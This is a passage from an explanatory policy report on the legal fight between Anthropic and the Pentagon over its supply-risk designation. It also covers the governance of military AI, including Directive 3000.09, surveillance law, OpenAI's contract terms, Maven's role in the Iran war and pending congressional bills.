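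The company in the earlier example, which makes radios for the Army and for hikers, might use Claude to write a program for the hikers' radio and reuse part of it in the Army's a year later. Lin's judgment protects the original use. But according to the trade associations' April brief, a Section 4713 exclusion covers anything a contractor uses to perform the affected contract, which might include the reused code. Neither court decided whether it does. The company may not know which code came from Claude, or whether any of its suppliers used Claude.

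Taft warned that the Pentagon might ask contractors to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. This would make the uncertainty riskier, because a company that signs a false certification could lose its contract and face legal claims, while giving up Claude unnecessarily means losing a useful tool.

This helps explain why the Blank Rome lawyers in Law360 raised the option of giving up Anthropic's products entirely. Doing so could be cheapest for a company that earns nearly all its money from the Pentagon. It seems excessive for a large firm with mainly commercial customers. Such a firm could instead keep Claude away from its defense teams and record who uses it.

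Lin canceled Hegseth's boycott, but contractors can still drop Claude if they decide that using it is too much trouble. If many drop it completely, Anthropic will lose some of the business that the boycott threatened.

### Anthropic's four arguments for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, petitioning both the original three judges and the full court, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Katsas and Rao seem unlikely to change their minds, so Anthropic's realistic hope is an en banc rehearing, in which all the court's active judges hear the case. A majority of those judges must vote to grant one.

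The petition covers two cases that the D.C. Circuit combined in June. The first is Anthropic's original challenge, and the newer one apparently concerned Hegseth's refusal that month to reconsider the designation.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026), Anthropic told the court that the case raised "questions of exceptional importance", a recognized ground for en banc rehearing. Its best support for this was its argument that the majority had read the statute to give the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic also warned that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. "Unchecked" is too strong, since an official must still find that national security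 requires an exclusion. But Henderson had also objected to the breadth of the majority's definition, and any agency head can use Section 4713.

Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had claimed urgency "in a single conclusory sentence" to skip the notice Congress required, and that the majority was wrong to excuse this as harmless. This is a good criticism of the ruling, but a weaker reason for the full court to step in, because Hegseth could repeat the designation with proper notice.

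The constitutional version of the same complaint has a better chance. Anthropic said the court's precedents require notice and a chance to respond before a national security designation, unless the government shows a particular need to act without them. It said it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The comparison probably refers to a 2001 decision in which the D.C. Circuit held that the State Department generally had to warn an Iranian opposition group before designating it. The court also applied a similar rule in the Hesai case in August. Two of its panels therefore appear to have treated similar complaints differently, and a main purpose of en banc review is to keep a court's decisions consistent.

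The free speech argument is the least suited to a rehearing. Anthropic pointed to the insults in Hegseth's post and to Lin's finding on the parallel designation. These are fair objections to Katsas's account of the motive, but in considering them the full court would mostly be weighing the same evidence again. A conflict with Lin does not help much either, because the federal rules on rehearing mention conflicts with the Supreme Court, the court's own decisions and other appeals courts, but not with a trial judge.

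A Pentagon spokesperson told CNBC that the department does not comment on pending litigation. The government may answer the petition only if the court asks it to.

### Whether the full court will take the case

Morse (2026) argues that rehearing is likely, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Lawfare published the article, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, on 20 November.

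The pattern shows that the full court will sometimes overrule its own judges in disputes over presidential power. The court's makeup also favors Anthropic, because Democratic presidents appointed most of the full court but neither judge in the September majority.

A rehearing is also more likely because no other appeals court can review a Section 4713 designation. Appeals courts often wait for other courts to consider a new legal question first, but this court can't. Unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes, Katsas's definition will govern every agency.

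But three reversals in eight years are weak evidence for a prediction. An estimate of Anthropic's chances would also have to count the pro-government rulings that the full court left in place over the same period. The D.C. Circuit rarely rehears any case en banc. Judges who dislike the September ruling may still hesitate to second-guess the Pentagon about a technology it considers vital in war. The Pentagon's removal of Claude has also made the case less urgent, though the exclusion still binds contractors. Anthropic probably has a much better chance than an ordinary petitioner, but calling its success likely seems too confident.

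Even a successful petition would not immediately end the exclusion. The D.C. Circuit normally sets aside the earlier judgment when it agrees to rehear a case, but Hegseth's designation would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which they refused to do in April. If the court denies the petition, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### The San Francisco judgment after the deadline to appeal

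Michael had played down Lin's judgment in September. He accused Anthropic of suing in San Francisco to get a friendly court and called the Washington case "the more important one". The accusation is weak, because Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and Congress chose the Washington court for challenges to the other designation. He was right that the Washington case mattered more for Pentagon contracts.

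The government had said it would appeal Lin's August judgment, and it had 60 days, until 26 October, to file a notice. Unless it did so or got more time, her judgment is final. The Ninth Circuit had paused the earlier appeal, against the March injunction, until the Washington case ended, and Anthropic's petition has delayed that. A permanent injunction normally makes an appeal over a preliminary one pointless anyway.

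An appeal against the final judgment would bring the government few practical benefits. Its lawyers had already disowned the boycott, its central purchasing agency was selling Claude at a discount, and the Section 4713 designation covered the Pentagon's contracts. The government would gain more from overturning the finding that it had violated the First Amendment. It could cite Katsas's view that a contract dispute caused the exclusion, although his opinion does not bind the Ninth Circuit and did not cover the ban or the boycott. If the Ninth Circuit sided with Lin, two appeals courts would have given opposite explanations for designations that Hegseth signed on the same day, making Supreme Court review more likely.

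The Washington petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's forecast appeared. The table shows the latest rulings known at that point.

| Measure | Latest ruling | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban | Lin permanently barred its enforcement | A Ninth Circuit appeal, if the government filed in time |
| Contractor boycott | Lin canceled it | The same |
| Section 3252 designation | Lin canceled it and sent the matter back to the Pentagon | The same, or a new designation based on new evidence |
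| Section 4713 designation | The Washington court upheld it | A rehearing, the Supreme Court or the Pentagon itself |

The Pentagon's yearly review of the Section 4713 designation is due by about 3 March 2027. Hegseth could use it to lift the exclusion without admitting it was unlawful. He would have less reason to if the new suppliers work well and accept the "all lawful uses" term.

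## Company limits or public rules for military AI

Neither Lin nor the Washington judges decided who should set limits on military AI. The main candidates are the companies that build the models, the executive branch acting within existing law, and Congress.

### The case for each decision-maker

Amodei has made the best-known case for letting developers set limits. A developer has usually tested its model more than any customer has and knows where it fails. An aircraft maker that tells an air force how much load a wing can bear is not vetoing its operations, and Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was largely the same kind of warning. He also thought a company should set limits where the law has not caught up with the technology.

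A developer's knowledge has limits, though. Anthropic knew how Claude Gov behaved in its own tests but not in military operations, because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. A ban on mass surveillance also depends on a judgment about what the government should be allowed to do, rather than a technical measurement, and engineers have no special claim to make that judgment.

Hegseth, Michael and Thayer want the elected government to decide within existing law. Trump made this official policy on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered the military and intelligence agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. He appealed to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that starts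 with the democratic process. On this view, a private veto is unaccountable, and also dangerous because soldiers have no time to negotiate if their software stops working in battle.

The fear of private control extends beyond officials. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a broader worry that contractors could shut off or restrict critical military systems for arbitrary reasons. It cites Maven, a targeting system that Palantir owns and licenses to the Army, as an example of the military's growing reliance on subscriptions.

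Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, including subcontractors. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, takes this to mean AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Trump's wording is a little narrower, because writing a restriction into a contract does not give a company the power to switch anything off. If he had issued this instruction in February, the Pentagon would have had a policy for dropping Anthropic without calling it a potential saboteur.

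Existing law on autonomous weapons is mostly a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite, which makes its officials' promises to obey the rules less reassuring. On civil liberties, the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed Trump's commitment to constitutional rights as "lip service".

Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats on military policy and spending, want Congress to write the rules. Anthropic's experience supports their position, because its limits bound the Pentagon only while it used Claude, which it has since replaced. A statute would apply to any model the Pentagon bought. Trump's memorandum also tells agencies to buy from several AI companies. This sensibly protects against dependence on one supplier, but it lets the Pentagon bypass any company that refuses a use.

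However, Congress is slow, and it may choose rules that allow more than Anthropic would. The leading Senate proposal does.

These positions conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. Developers are well placed to warn the Pentagon about what a model cannot do reliably. Congress has a much better claim than developers to decide how the government may use citizens' personal data. The military should not have to consult either of them during an attack.

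### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what a person has selected.

Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on how precisely a person chose its targets. If an officer fires a missile at a particular formation of enemy tanks, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself at the end. If she sets it to destroy any tank of a certain model that it finds in a valley, it is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

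Some autonomous weapons have an operator who monitors and can stop them. Academics describe these weapons as having a human "on the loop" and semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

The directive does not ban any of these weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that US policy permits the military to develop and use lethal autonomous weapons, despite news reports to the contrary. The central requirement is that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon, and by making sure that its use follows the law of war. No one has to approve each shot. In 2018 the US government described "appropriate"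 as a flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment that applies to every situation.

The directive is more demanding about testing and approval:

- The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, and test it again after changes.
- A weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input.
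- Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops use them.

The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, has one of the three votes on development, and he negotiated for the Pentagon against Anthropic's limits.

Some weapons do not need this senior review, such as systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Congress began requiring notice of these waivers in the fiscal 2026 defense act. According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, the Pentagon has 30 days to tell the defense committees which weapon the waiver covers, why it was necessary and how long it should last.

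Rules also depend on people following them. A congressional watchdog reported in October that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons that recognize targets.

Trump's June memorandum ordered Hegseth to update the 2023 directive within 90 days. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September, so a new version may already have replaced it. Hegseth must give the defense committees an explanation of any change within 30 days, but he does not need their permission.

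### Surveillance law and purchased data

No single statute governs how the Pentagon may use AI to analyze information about Americans. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so officials often need a warrant. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires agencies to get a special court's approval for much of their domestic wiretapping for foreign intelligence. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, restricts how intelligence agencies collect and keep information about Americans, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the military's role in domestic law enforcement.

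Much of this law does not cover data that a company is willing to sell. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, which can end up with data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not think the decision required a warrant for commercially available data. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying such records, but the Senate did not vote on it.

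These rules also mostly govern how an agency obtains information. They put fewer limits on what it may learn by combining millions of records it already has, a task that AI makes easier.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers agreed to

OpenAI published part of its Pentagon contract on 28 February, the day after the two sides reached agreement. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols".

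OpenAI relied heavily on technical controls. It provides the models only through the cloud, runs and updates its own safety filters, and has engineers with security clearances working with the government. It expects to be able to verify for itself that the Pentagon respects the red lines. Anthropic had no comparable controls for Claude Gov.

The Michael memo warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation. Yet within hours of Hegseth's post, the Pentagon had agreed to terms that seem to give OpenAI more power to interfere than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon could answer that it trusted OpenAI, which had accepted its principle. But the designation would then depend on whether the Pentagon trusts a supplier rather than on what the supplier can physically do.

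OpenAI's control is also hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, unless OpenAI's filters block only what the government has agreed they should. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

The company argues that later changes in the law cannot weaken its terms, because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, but the one about human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, so a looser directive might also weaken the human control requirement.

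The terms for Grok, Gemini and the other models on classified systems are harder to judge. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to all AI companies. A supplier that accepted only the standard "any lawful use" language from Hegseth's January memorandum would have no contractual limit on the Pentagon's use of its model beyond the law.

The table compares the rules for three uses. Anthropic's column shows the limits that applied to Claude Gov, and the law column uses the 2023 directive.

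| Use | Law and Pentagon policy | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strike with no human decision on the target | Allowed after testing and, usually, senior review | Forbidden | Forbidden only where other rules require human control, though the cloud-only setup is a practical obstacle |
| Bulk analysis of purchased data on Americans | Probably allowed for a foreign intelligence purpose | Forbidden | Forbidden since 2 March if the surveillance is deliberate |
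| Target suggestions that a person approves | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### A strike with no human decision

Suppose a drone patrols an area behind enemy lines. A model on board identifies a truck as a missile launcher and fires, although no person has seen the truck.

Directive 3000.09 permits this if the weapon has passed its tests and reviews and a commander used proper judgment in sending it there. Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare forbids it.

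OpenAI's red line also appears to forbid this strike, but its contract is weaker. In the wording OpenAI published, the Pentagon agreed only that the model would not direct such weapons by itself where the law or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The directive requires human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control of the weapon. The contract's ban may therefore not apply to the strike.

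OpenAI's better protection is that it does not install its models on devices such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone that has lost contact with its base, one of the main situations where militaries want autonomy. But if the drone has a good connection, a model in a distant data center could choose the target and send the command. OpenAI would then depend on its filters and staff to notice this use.

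The best argument against requiring a human decision is that people also make terrible mistakes, especially when they are tired or under fire. In another 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Officials have also suggested that the United States may have to build such weapons if its competitors do.

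Whether that is a good reason to drop Anthropic's limit depends on how reliable the models are. Testing can partly settle this, but it can't resolve the moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

### Bulk analysis of purchased data

Suppose a Pentagon office is looking for a foreign agent in an American city. It buys a year of location records from a million phones and uses a model to find everyone whose movements resemble the agent's, though nearly all these people are innocent.

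The purchase needs no warrant under the Defense Intelligence Agency's interpretation of the law. Because the search has a foreign intelligence purpose, the Pentagon's rules would probably allow it but restrict how the office handled the results, while Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would forbid the search.

OpenAI's original terms did little to change the legal position. They ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the existing laws and orders. A search with a lawful purpose is arguably not unconstrained. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reasonably suggested that OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance was "misleading at best".

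On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

In one way the clause goes further than Anthropic's limit, because it does not mention "mass" surveillance and so seems to cover the deliberate tracking of even one American. But the word "deliberate" leaves a gap, since the office in the example could say that it was tracking the agent and that the other million people were incidental. The clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer might interpret it as forbidding only what is already illegal.

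Even with these weaknesses, the clause seems to conflict with the Pentagon's insistence that no company could add limits to those in the law. One day before the date on Hegseth's designation letters, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had accepted a written limit on something the law arguably allows. OpenAI said the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, so officials may not have seen the clause as a concession. In that case, the Pentagon and Anthropic may also have been close to agreement on surveillance, which would fit Michael's "very close" email of 4 March.

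The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect any proof that OpenAI's red lines will hold. Secrecy would also make it hard to check compliance with a statute. But congressional committees can demand classified reports from the Pentagon, while the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of what its engineers see.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Maven analyzes satellite images, drone footage and other sensor data, and helps officers decide what to attack. In court filings that came to light in June, the Pentagon revealed that Maven had used a government version of Grok, as well as Claude, in the war with Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had supported strikes with more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

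Existing law, Anthropic's limits and OpenAI's terms all allow this use, provided a person approves the targets. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not apply to Maven. It also allows even a semi-autonomous weapon to find, rank and suggest targets if an operator makes the selection. Anthropic's limit covers only strikes with no human involved. OpenAI's contract bars a model from taking over a decision that requires human approval, which does not happen when a person gives that approval.

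During the war a US strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and called the attack unlawful. Human Rights Watch said it should be investigated as a war crime.

AI's role in the strike is uncertain. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026).

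In a Bloomberg interview in June, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. He said any such use would not have violated the company's red lines, and he emphasized that a human makes the final decision.

He was right about what the limits cover, but his answer shows how little they could do about the most important military use of Claude. A company that cannot see how its model is performing cannot learn from a disaster or warn the customer about recurring mistakes. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, if its engineers can see enough of the work.

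The strike also raises doubts about whether human approval is enough. If an old record wrongly lists a school as a military building, a model may suggest it as a target, and the officer who checks the suggestion may rely on the same record. The human rights groups had warned in March that approval means little without time to assess a target. The officer also needs an independent way to find errors.

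US forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help on the first day of the war, or about one every 86 seconds. This does not prove that anyone rushed, because twenty teams working in parallel would have had almost half an hour for each target, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war. The pace still matters, and none of the three sets of rules specifies a minimum time for human review.

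The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to address this. It argues that a person should approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", rather than rubber-stamp a machine's suggestions. In ARI's own poll, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The poll result is weak support for any particular rule, since the Pentagon would say its current practice already meets that standard.

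### The proposals in Congress

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI in early summer. Reed and Coons had the most success. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, finished a draft of the annual defense authorization bill that largely follows theirs, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

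The Senate draft would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law and explain more fully what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. A separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would go further and ban using AI to choose nuclear targets.

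The draft would not ban the drone strike on the truck. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. These rules would therefore forbid less than Anthropic's limit did. But they would apply whichever company the Pentagon bought from, and Hegseth could not remove them by rewriting a directive. The rules might be hard to enforce, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that is supposed to test the weapons.

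The Senate draft is less specific about surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June listed domestic surveillance among the risks of advanced AI, but only where it raises issues under the Fourth Amendment or federal privacy law. If buying data from a broker raises no such issues, that wording does not cover the gap that worried Amodei.

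The House version contains the proposal closest to the problem of Maven. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including developing targets, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. But the Pentagon would decide what the guidelines contained. Liang found the House version less specific overall and more deferential to the Pentagon, and ARI told lawmakers that it did not match the scale of the change in warfare.

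A separate U.S. Senate bill, S. 4697, would define autonomous weapons more broadly than the directive does. The bill covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the directive covers those that can "select and engage" them. Because of the word "or", the bill could include weapons that only identify targets and leave the decision to fire to a person.

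*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) sees both chambers' defense bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. Neither chamber's rules were law by the autumn. The House advanced its version, but the Senate's 50–46 vote on 14 July fell short of the number needed to start debate. According to MeriTalk, Democratic leader Chuck Schumer objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the total cost, not to the AI provisions. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still referred to the defense authorization by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests it had not yet passed.

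Congress passes a defense authorization almost every year, so some version will probably become law. The AI rules are less certain, because negotiators can drop or weaken them when they combine the House and Senate bills.

Meanwhile, on 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's organizers, in an internal memo of 30 November, set a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating. They plan to discuss its legal powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, they wrote, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".
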